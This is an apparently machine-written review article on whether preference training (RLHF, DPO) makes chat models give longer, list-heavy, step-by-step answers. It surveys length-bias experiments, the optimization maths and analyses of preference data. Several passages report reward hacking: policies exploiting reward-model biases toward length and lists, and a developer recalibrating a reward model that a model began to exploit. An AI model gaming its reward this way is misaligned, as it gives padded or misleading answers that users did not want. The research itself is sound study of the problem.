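# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make chat models give step-by-step detail?

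## What preference training is, and what counts as step-by-step detail

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage in building chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers collect judgements of which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chat models trained this way often answer a short question with a long, structured list of steps. Preference training may cause this tendency, people may simply want such answers, or the tendency may come from another part of the model's development.

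### Length, information, format and procedure

A model asked how to remove limescale from a kettle could answer in one sentence: "Boil equal parts white vinegar and water in it, leave it for an hour, then rinse it out." It could answer in padded prose: "Limescale is something that a great many kettle owners run into sooner or later, and it is nothing to worry about. There are various ways of dealing with it. A mild household acid such as vinegar will generally do the job, and once the job is done your kettle should be free of limescale again." Or it could give a numbered list: "1. Choose a descaling liquid. 2. Add it to the kettle. 3. Heat the kettle. 4. Give the liquid time to work. 5. Rinse the kettle thoroughly."

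Only the single unformatted sentence is specific enough to follow. The padded answer is three times as long but less useful, because it leaves out the proportions, the waiting time and the rinse. The list leaves out which liquid to use, how much and for how long, even though it looks the most like a set of instructions.

Length is the number of words, or of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Information is how much the answer tells the reader. Format covers lists, headings, bold text and the like. Procedural detail is content that tells the reader what to do, in order and specifically enough to act on. Each can go up by itself, or nearly. Repeating a sentence adds length only. Putting numbers in front of clauses adds format. A remark that limescale is mostly calcium carbonate, which acids dissolve, adds information but no instruction. Changing "leave it for a while"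 to "leave it for an hour" adds procedural detail without adding a word. (Procedural detail is itself a kind of information, so strictly it rises alone only when some other fact makes way for it.)

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested the effects of length and information separately. GPT-4 judged answers to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a test that compares two models' answers. They measured information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is given the question. Pasting the same answer three times over added length but no information, and its win rate, the share of comparisons that the judge awards it, fell below the original's 50%. Answers to a request for thoroughness held more information than the originals and won more often, and the reverse was true of answers to a request for brevity.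 In ordinary answers, information increased with word count, so a study that counts only words cannot show which of the two a judge is responding to. However, conditional entropy does not distinguish a fact about calcium carbonate from an instruction to wait an hour.

Format also needs to be considered separately. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) distinguishes a preference for lists, links, bold text and emojis from the better-known preference for length, and reports this format preference in both human evaluators and models used in their place.

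The closest thing to a direct measure of procedural detail comes from *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), which defines a procedure as a "goal-conditioned sequence of actions" and checks whether a model's steps contain a failure that would stop the reader reaching the goal. One task asks for spiced glazed nuts made in a slow cooker. The model wrote all eight numbered steps but left out the cooking times, the heat settings and whether the lid should be on. Another task concerns the sale of a share in a jointly owned apartment, and the model's five steps omitted the 30 days that the seller must wait for the co-owners to respond. Both answers are formatted as complete procedures but lack details the reader needs to reach the goal. The measure records whether a procedure would fail, which is not quite the same as how much detail it contains. The paper also cites an estimate that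 users seek how-to advice in about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations.

Much of the literature uses less precise measures. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human judgements on model answers, annotators rate each answer on a five-point scale from succinct to verbose. An answer can be rated most verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", and a very long list usually counts as verbose even when every item is short. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "chattiness" to mean growing length together with heavy formatting and emojis. Results stated in these terms give little evidence of whether a model has become better at telling people what to do, or even more inclined to do it.

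"Detail-seeking" is not an established technical term, and it can mean two different things. It can mean a tendency to supply detail that nobody asked for, which is what most of the argument over preference training concerns. It can also mean a tendency to ask the user for details before answering, which chat models may do too little. In *Overcoming RLHF*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) observed chatbots responding to vague requests with wrong assumptions, long hedged answers or refusals. Neither tendency shows that a model has detail as a goal, because a tendency is only a pattern in which answers the model gives and how often. Counts of words or bullet points can't provide evidence of a goal. That would require, for example, observing a model work around obstacles to deliver steps when a plain answer would have served.

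### The training sequence

A chat model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. At this stage it continues text but does not yet answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, which continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then a string of unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, which adds the later training stages to a Llama 3.1 base, answered in two sentences. Taken together, those stages can evidently shorten an answer as well as lengthen it.

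Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It keeps the same next-token objective but trains the model to imitate example answers. If the examples are full of numbered lists, the model learns to write numbered lists at this stage, before preference training begins.

The next stage collects preference pairs. The model produces two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$, and a judge picks the better one. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe most later work started from, used about 33,000 prompts at this stage. Lambert notes that in most of the popular open datasets for direct preference optimization, described below, the judge is now a strong language model, so feedback called "human" sometimes comes from a model.

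From these choices developers fit a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

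A single number per answer doesn't record why the judge chose as they did. If annotators pick the longer kettle answer because it gives the waiting time, a reward model can fit their choices by scoring either waiting times or length highly, and both may fit the training pairs equally well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue formally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data, so a feature irrelevant to quality can be indistinguishable from one that matters. They argue that more data of the same sort does not remove the problem.

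The last step is policy optimization. The policy, $\pi$, is the chat model in training, and the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy from before preference training. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its strength. Without this penalty, the policy could drift into odd text that scores well but is far from anything on which the reward model is accurate.

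This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof starts by dividing the objective by $-\beta$. This gives the KL distance between the policy and the distribution on the right-hand side, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. A KL distance is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

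The best policy is the reference model with every answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. Suppose the reference model gives the one-sentence kettle answer three times as often as the numbered list, and the reward model scores the list one point higher. With β at 2, the sentence is still more common, by about 1.8 to 1. With β at 0.5, the list is about two and a half times as common as the sentence, and with β at 0.1, it is more than 7,000 times as common. Yet a one-point difference in reward means that judges would choose the sentence in more than a quarter of comparisons. A modest majority preference among judges can therefore lead the model to give one kind of answer almost every time, even with no error in the reward model, because the penalty for departing from the reference model is small. A finite training run may not reach the optimum, so these figures show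 the direction of the effect rather than predict its size. Under the same formula, an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability still has zero probability after preference training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) solves the equation above for the reward, which gives β times the logarithm of $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so this term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving only the policy and the reference model. Developers can therefore train directly on the pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the updates are strongest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong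 way round. The reward is implicit in how far the policy has moved from the reference model on each answer, and any leaning towards length or lists in the pairs can enter the policy this way too.

Current recipes have more stages than this outline. Tülu 3 follows supervised fine-tuning and DPO with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Several developers in 2026 train specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Lambert adds that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so outsiders usually cannot tell which stage introduced a habit in a commercial chatbot.

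### What would show that preference training is the cause

A chat model that answers the kettle question in twelve steps may have learned to write that way from its supervised examples, so that answer alone isn't evidence of what preference training did. Better evidence comes from giving the model the same prompts immediately before and immediately after preference training, and measuring the same property in both sets of answers. Answers with more of the property should also receive a higher reward, and changing the reward should change the result. Otherwise, a rise might be a side effect of the optimizer. Researchers had largely dismissed the growth in answer length under RLHF as an artefact of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, until Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined it in *A Long Way to Go*.

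Their design is a good model for the test. They sampled answers to the same held-out questions before and after PPO, then grouped the answers by length in bands of 20 tokens to see how much the reward had improved among answers of similar length. They also ran PPO again with a simple function of length in place of the learned reward model. They measured the length of answers, so the design can show that preference training makes answers longer but not that it adds steps.

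Control runs also help identify what caused a change. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward, the model's factual accuracy dropped. They could attribute the drop to the penalty because an otherwise identical run without it showed no drop. Comparing just two outputs gives weaker evidence. Lambert prints Tülu 3 70B's answers to "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" before and after DPO. The first is four paragraphs of prose, and the second is a long document of numbered and bulleted points with what he judges to be similar information. The length and format clearly changed, but this is only one question, and it doesn't call for a procedure.

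There are three competing explanations for why chat models give step-by-step detail. The first is that the reward model scores long and list-like answers higher than their usefulness warrants, and optimization exploits the error. The second is that people want fuller answers and training teaches models to give them; *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length carried more weight than any other feature it measured in participants' ratings of answers. The third is that the detail comes from outside preference training, either from the supervised examples or from how companies deploy their models. If so, much of the detail should already appear in the model's answers before preference training begins. The first two explanations both predict that detail will rise with the reward, so telling them apart requires comparing the reward model's scores with people's choices between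 answers that differ in little besides their detail.

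## The view that the reward model drives the detail

The first of the three explanations is that chat models give so much detail because people mildly prefer fuller answers, or because the reward model scores such answers somewhat too highly. Optimization would amplify even a small leaning, because it pushes the chat model towards whatever scores well and length is easy to add. The answers would then end up far longer than the judges' choices called for. The evidence for this explanation is good on length, thinner on lists, and almost absent on procedural steps.

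### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Before preference training, a hypothetical model gives a detailed answer to some question 30% of the time and a brief one 70% of the time. The reward model scores the detailed answer 0.5 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, judges would choose the detailed answer over the brief one in about 62% of comparisons.

The optimal policy multiplies the original odds of a detailed answer, 30 to 70, by a factor that depends on β:

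$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.3}{0.7}\cdot e^{\,0.5/\beta}$$

The model gives the detailed answer about 41% of the time at β = 1, about 76% at β = 0.25, and about 98% at β = 0.1, although the judges' preference is the same in all three cases. The objective does not require the model to give detailed answers as often as people prefer them.

The value of β means little unless we know the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different chat models, because one spreads its scores more widely.

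The same arithmetic applies to length, which varies continuously. Suppose the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and every extra token adds 0.01 to the reward, so that 50 extra tokens are again worth half a point. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(reward/β) gives another bell curve of the same width, with its mean moved up by

$$\frac{0.01 \times 50^2}{\beta}\ \text{tokens}$$

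That is an increase of 25 tokens at β = 1, 100 at β = 0.25 and 250 at β = 0.1. The last increase puts the new average five standard deviations above the old one, at a length the reference model almost never writes. If the judges compared answers from that model, they saw almost none that long, and the reward model is extrapolating from shorter text. The calculation assumes that the score keeps rising at the same rate at these lengths, whether or not people would still choose the longer answer. Experiments have found this kind of growth in length.

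### The 2023 experiments on length

Singhal and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this account. They used LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters, which are small and weak by current standards, so the figures are out of date. They chose three sets of preference pairs that were labelled in different ways. WebGPT is the only one in which people directly compared two answers for a study, in this case long answers to open-ended questions. Stack holds technical questions from the StackExchange websites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD consists of conversations with synthetic labels. A model wrote the preferred and rejected answers under different prompts, for example with an added request to be unhelpful.

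| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Answers got longer on all three datasets. The experimenters cut off answers at about 256 tokens, which kept the growth on Stack modest. The average there was 257, so most answers ran into the limit.

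The third row of the table comes from Singhal and colleagues' comparison of answers within 20-token length bands. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. (The paper's text puts the share of the gain due to length on WebGPT and RLCD at 70% to 90%, but the figures in its table work out to 98% and 73%.) This estimate is weaker on WebGPT and Stack, where the lengths before and after training barely overlapped and left few answers to compare. They therefore repeated the analysis with three times the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The share not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD.

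In the length-only runs, the reward was this formula:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward depends only on an answer's length and is highest at a target $L$, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, then compared answers from the models trained on this reward with those from the starting model. The length-only runs scored within two points of ordinary RLHF on WebGPT and slightly higher than it on the other two datasets.

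The simulated annotators probably do not judge answers by length alone. Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-trained model won 56% with 118 tokens. RLCD showed the same pattern. Training for length had evidently changed what the answers said as well as how long they were. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetition and filler are improbable under the reference model, so reaching the target length with descriptive text would incur a smaller penalty. When they removed the penalty, WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

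The preference labels favour longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would match the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet when the researchers scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. They traced this difference to the way reward models learn. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero throughout training. The pairs that the reward model learned to separate by a wide margin were mostly ones where the longer answer was preferred. When it scored the wrong answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one. The reward model seems to have learned to favour length from a small number of easy pairs, then applied that rule to all the others.

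### What changing the training did

Singhal and colleagues also tried seven ways of stopping the growth in length. Four changed the PPO stage: tripling the KL penalty, leaving very long answers out of the updates, adding a length penalty to the reward, and rescaling the reward to keep it steady. The other three changed the reward model's training data. One balanced the preference pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each length difference, another added pairs in which the rejected answer was a good answer to a different question, and the third kept only pairs on which the reward model had low confidence. Each cell below gives the mean length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO. A dash marks a combination with no result, usually because the reward failed to rise during training.

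| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Triple KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Rescaled reward | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Balanced pairs | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

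No intervention worked on every dataset. Several nearly halved the length of WebGPT answers with little loss of quality, but the same changes had almost no effect on length on Stack or made the answers worse on RLCD. Balancing the pairs so that they no longer favoured longer answers left the reward model's accuracy on WebGPT at 53%, barely better than a coin toss. On RLCD, it only lowered the correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.62.

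On Stack, however, balancing the pairs used to train the reward model reduced answers to 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model. Ordinary PPO had lengthened them to the limit, and the simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers. The two runs used the same optimizer and differed only in the reward model's training pairs.

Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, which often favour a short refusal. Its scores correlated with answer length at about −0.3, and PPO on this reward did not lengthen the answers. If PPO itself caused answers to grow, they should have grown here too.

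### Lists and summaries

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found the same kind of amplification in formatting. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, turned each into a reward model using the same human preference data, and optimized a chat model against each one. They used a simple text pattern to count the answers that contained lists. In the preference data, roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers did. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to about 50% with three of the five reward models, and also when the reward was the average of all five.

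The annotators had shown no overall preference for lists, so the reward models did more than amplify a majority preference. Lists may have come with something the annotators did value, such as covering more options, and the reward models may have learned to reward the format instead. Only three of the five reward models raised the figure to that level. All five learned from the same judgements, so differences between the resulting chat models must come from how each reward model generalized. Averaging the scores did not solve the problem because too many of the reward models shared the error.

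In the data for summarizing Reddit posts, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, yet reinforcement learning on the averaged reward doubled the length of the model's summaries. It also doubled the amount of text they shared with the original post, so some of the added length was copied. As with harmlessness, the direction of the change depended on what was rewarded. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded factual consistency in summaries of news articles, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a brief, vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

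*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) measured answer length in 7-billion-parameter models trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. PPO lengthened answers by 2% for BLOOMZ, 7% for LLaMA and 34% for Alpaca. The paper describes the correlation between reward and length as strong, but reports correlations of 0.39 for BLOOMZ, 0.26 for LLaMA and 0.18 for Alpaca. Alpaca had the weakest correlation but by far the most growth, so a correlation across a whole test set is a poor guide to how much optimization will lengthen answers. One likely reason is that the correlation mixes questions that need long answers with questions that do not, whereas the optimizer responds to differences between answers to the same question.

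Their remedy was to train the reward model alongside a small helper network that absorbed the length signal, then discard the helper before PPO. Alpaca's answers then grew by 14% instead of 34%, and human annotators preferred the new model to the ordinary one 57% of the time, counting ties as half, though the sample was small. In a separate run, they used the helper network alone as the reward. Answers grew almost exactly as much as under ordinary PPO, but a separate reward model not used in training scored them below the starting model's answers, so answers can evidently get longer without getting better.

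Shen and colleagues also tested the effect of β directly, on Reddit summaries. The summaries had an average length of 51 with β at 0.05 and 220 with no KL penalty. GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones by 58% to 42%.

### Growth without a separate reward model

DPO lengthens answers too. When Singhal and colleagues used it on their three datasets, mean length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack, and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. PPO lengthened answers more on all three.

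Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found a larger effect with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Although these gaps were only three or four tokens, DPO produced answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data. They trained with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and lower values gave longer answers, as the formula predicts. Most of the growth on dialogue came within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when answers nearly doubled in length and the win rate peaked. After that, only the length and the distance from the reference model kept rising.

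Park and colleagues attribute this to DPO's implicit reward, which is β times the log ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. On answers from the preference data, this reward had little relation to length. On the policy's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward. They interpret this as the same failure that affects ordinary reward models, which are reliable on answers like those they were trained on but biased on new ones.

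However, some of that correlation comes from how the implicit reward is calculated. The log ratio for an answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, which are positive on average in text that the policy itself writes. A longer answer therefore tends to get a higher implicit reward even if training had nothing to do with length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the related claim that the DPO objective is itself sensitive to length. If so, part of the growth in length under DPO comes from the algorithm and would appear even if the preference pairs did not favor longer answers. The evidence that the reward is responsible is clearer for PPO, where experimenters changed the reward but not the optimizer.

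### Newer models

The best recent replication, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), uses newer models but not much larger ones. Li, Lou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with their separate reasoning mode switched off, against a learned reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests, the 8B model's answers grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. The 4B model's answers also doubled in length, and its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8.

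A current reward model still doubled the length of answers, but the extra length was not needed for the improvement. When Li and colleagues scaled down the reward for answers that were long relative to the rest of their group, the 8B model scored 92.8 with 1,178 tokens, almost exactly its original length, and the 4B model scored 85.9 with 1,377. On AlpacaEval, training without this scaling lengthened the 4B model's answers from 737 tokens to 1,993 and lowered its score from 40.1 to 33.9.

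Commercial developers publish much less about this. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes reward models that preferred longer outputs to concise ones that may have been better. Checks before training often did not prevent this, so the developers monitored length during reinforcement learning and recalibrated the reward model whenever the chat model began to exploit it. This concerns long chains of reasoning, not the steps in an answer to a user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds correlations of about 0.27 to 0.47 between reward and length, though a correlation alone does not show that the scores are wrong.

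### Longer answers may be better answers

Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be worth rewarding if longer answers tell people more. In one of their WebGPT examples, the longer answer is an improvement. The question is which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and explained why the other options were wrong. In another example, on why adults don't roll out of bed, the added text is mostly padding. The original answer was a single sentence about muscle memory. The later one adds safety concerns, medical conditions and medication, and ends by calling the matter mostly one of "choice and comfort".

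The objection does not weaken the causal claim. Whether or not the extra text was useful, answers got longer when the reward favoured length and did not when it favoured harmlessness or factual consistency.

Some of the most quoted figures are ambiguous. Only 2% of the WebGPT gain was independent of length, but the calculation counts a useful extra paragraph as length. If fuller answers deserve higher scores, a good reward model should encourage longer answers. The success of the length-only reward is also ambiguous. It shows that the learned reward added little that the simulated annotators could detect, but not that the added text was worthless, especially since the resulting answers beat longer ones drawn from the starting model.

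The strongest evidence against the objection comes from the runs in which shorter answers did as well or better. These include the balanced reward model on Stack, the human comparisons by Shen and colleagues, and the Qwen3-8B run in which the model improved while its answers stayed about the same length. If the extra length had been mainly information that people wanted, answers without it should have done worse. Language models judged most of these comparisons, and they tend to favour longer text, which makes the wins for shorter answers on Stack more convincing. A gap of four tokens between preferred and rejected answers also doesn't show that people want answers twice as long. People may still value some of the extra length, but only tests on rewritten answers can separate that preference from the reward model's error.

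None of these studies counts procedural steps. Eisenstein and colleagues come closest, but their text pattern detects lists, whether of instructions, reasons or products. The papers' printed examples suggest that correcting the reward model for length can leave the steps in place. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a user asks which stretches to do after waking, and ordinary PPO and the corrected reward model both led to numbered lists with instructions for each stretch.

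Singhal and colleagues include an example question about how to detect when the power cord is unplugged from a phone running the Symbian operating system. Before PPO, the model replied with three numbered links. After PPO, it gave numbered instructions, including the name of a function to call and advice on units of time. The new answer is longer and much more specific, but its instructions are for Android rather than Symbian.

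## The view that people want the detail

The growth in length under training does not settle whether people wanted the extra text. The second explanation is that they did, or at least that they wanted the information that came with it. Somebody who asks how to descale a kettle needs the proportions and the waiting time, so an annotator who picks the answer that includes both is judging well. The reward model would then learn people's real preference for concrete, usable answers, and the chat model would learn to give such answers.

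If people want step-by-step detail, they should prefer answers that tell them what to do over equally long answers that don't. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The paper, first released in October 2025, examines seven sets of preference data.

### From pairs of answers to preferences

Most earlier studies picked a feature in advance, such as length, and measured how much judges favoured it. Movva and colleagues wanted to find which features judges favoured without guessing them first.

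They first turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and then subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. This removes much of what the two answers share. If both are about descaling a kettle, but one gives instructions and the other recommends a patient attitude to housework, the result should mainly reflect the contrast between instructions and attitude.

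The difference is still a list of unlabeled numbers. A sparse autoencoder, here a very small neural network, learns to rebuild it from a short list of features, using only a few for each pair. The researchers trained one with 32 features for each dataset, and an average pair uses about four of them. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of it, negative if the second does, and zero if the pair doesn't differ in that respect. The training data doesn't include which answer people chose, so the features describe how the answers differ, including in ways people may not care about.

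Next, GPT-5 puts each feature into words. It reads five pairs with especially high values for the feature and proposes a description of how the answers differ. It does this five times with different samples. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 other pairs, marking which answer fits it better. The researchers keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

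The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the two answers, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Because the formula includes $\ell$, $\beta_j$ measures how well the feature predicts people's choices between answers of the same length.

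Movva and colleagues also report each result as a change in win rate, which is how much more often answer A wins when it has more of the feature than when answer B does. A figure of +17% therefore means that the answer with more of the feature wins roughly 58.5% of the time and the other answer 41.5%, a gap of 17 percentage points.

### Steps, directness and lists

The results below come from four of the datasets. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the two answers differ on the feature.

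| Data | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions, without ethical or systemic critique | +36% | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Actionable steps rather than abstract advice on mindset | +17% | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Gradual preparation before acting | +13% | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Cultural or spiritual reflections rather than practical details | −25% | 27% |
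| Community Alignment | Narrative prose rather than lists | −48% | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Markdown formatting: headings, lists, bold text | +19% | 45% |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement rather than actionable guidance | +10% | 18% |
| Reddit | Concrete, actionable advice | 0% | 15% |
| PRISM | High-level response without lists or step-by-step instructions | +5% | 16% |
| PRISM | Concrete, actionable suggestions | −1% | 12% |

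The +17% for actionable steps in Community Alignment is the most direct evidence available that people prefer procedural detail, because the feature describes instructions rather than words or bullet points and the regression holds length constant. The +36% is larger, but its label combines directness, practicality and the absence of a lecture, so it is hard to say which of these qualities people were rewarding. The −48% concerns format, so a list of reasons or products would beat prose on this measure just as a list of instructions would. The Chatbot Arena figure also measures format. Visitors to that website ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and *VibeCheck* (2024) had already found that they tend to favour Markdown and typographic emphasis.

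Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choice of answer in writing, and their reasons fit the statistics. Movva and colleagues left these explanations out of the method and used them to check its results. In 5,000 cases, a language model judged whether the annotator's reason matched any of the features active in that pair. It found a match 60% of the time, compared with 33% for inactive features drawn at random. One annotator chose a cycling itinerary because the list made the route easier to read and understand. Another chose sketching advice that went from circles and squares to spheres and cylinders, and called it helpful to a beginner.

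However, the figures depend heavily on what the annotators had to choose between. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers reflecting "diverse values", and the annotators were starting conversations about values. Many of the rejected answers therefore moralized or wandered off the subject. When a beginner asked for help building a website, the preferred answer started with the site's purpose and audience, and the rejected one started with the environmental impact of web hosting. That choice shows a preference for relevance at least as much as for detail. Similarly, a preference for steps over advice on mindset does not imply that people would prefer twelve steps to four, or to one good sentence.

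The regression also doesn't separate the features from one another. It adjusts for length but uses a separate equation for each feature, so if steps usually come as a numbered list, some of the +17% may be due to the list format. All the results are correlations. Movva and colleagues add that a model can learn a feature that doesn't cause people's choices, as may have happened with lists in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

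The researchers also removed all non-English conversations. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, because they expected correctness to dominate people's choices on them. Removing these prompts is sensible for a study of subjective preferences, but it leaves out many requests for technical instructions, where a missing step does the most damage.

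### Where the preference weakens

Reddit users, by contrast, tended to favour anecdotes and encouragement over actionable guidance, and a separate feature for concrete, actionable advice made no difference to the win rate. People wrote the comments in this dataset, and the preferred comment in each pair had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. Upvotes often come from people who enjoyed a comment rather than people who needed the advice, so they are weaker evidence of what the person asking wanted. The verbal descriptions of the features are also rough, since concise, direct advice raised the win rate by 31% while long, detailed explanations or personal anecdotes raised it by 29%.

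PRISM gives little support either. Its annotators talked to 21 different models, often about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, which seldom involve a procedure. Actionable suggestions had almost no association with their choices, and they chose answers without lists or steps slightly more often. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data show a gain of 6% for specific, actionable details, but that label also covers well-aimed clarifying questions. The preference data for Tülu 3 show a gain of 27% for structured, instructional answers. But Lambert notes that strong language models now supply the judgements in most popular open datasets for DPO, so that figure may not reflect human choices at all.

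People who judge the same kind of answers disagree too. Movva and colleagues let $\beta_j$ vary between Community Alignment annotators and assumed that the individual values follow a bell curve. For prose over lists, the mean is −0.37 and the standard deviation is 0.42, the largest of any feature. The researchers estimate that 18% of annotators have a value above zero, which means they prefer prose. For direct, practical suggestions, the mean is 0.39 and the standard deviation is 0.22. By the same reasoning, only about 4% of annotators would lean against them. The preference for practical content is much more widely shared than the preference for bullet points, and a chat model that gives everyone a list disappoints a sizeable minority.

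French voters' choices suggest that answers with lists win because of other features that accompany the lists. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a government-run site similar to Chatbot Arena. Before any adjustment, each standard deviation increase in the number of list items was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. This fell to 6.6% after adjusting for other formatting, and to a statistically insignificant 1.7% after also adjusting for length, vocabulary and sentence structure. Bold text still raised the odds by 11.0% and length by 8.3%. These effects are small, since an 8.3% increase in odds means the longer answer wins an otherwise even contest 52% of the time. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that longer answers may be more complete, so adjusting for length can remove the effect of quality as well as bias.

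### How much information people want

Length may therefore matter to people mainly because of what it carries. Hu and colleagues build this idea into a model of how judges decide. They divide the quality $Q$ of an answer $z$ to a question $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(z\mid x) \propto D(z\mid x) + H(z\mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer for reasons unrelated to length, such as its consistency and lack of toxicity. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information, measured by conditional entropy. On this account, the judge prefers a longer answer when its extra words add information without making it less desirable.

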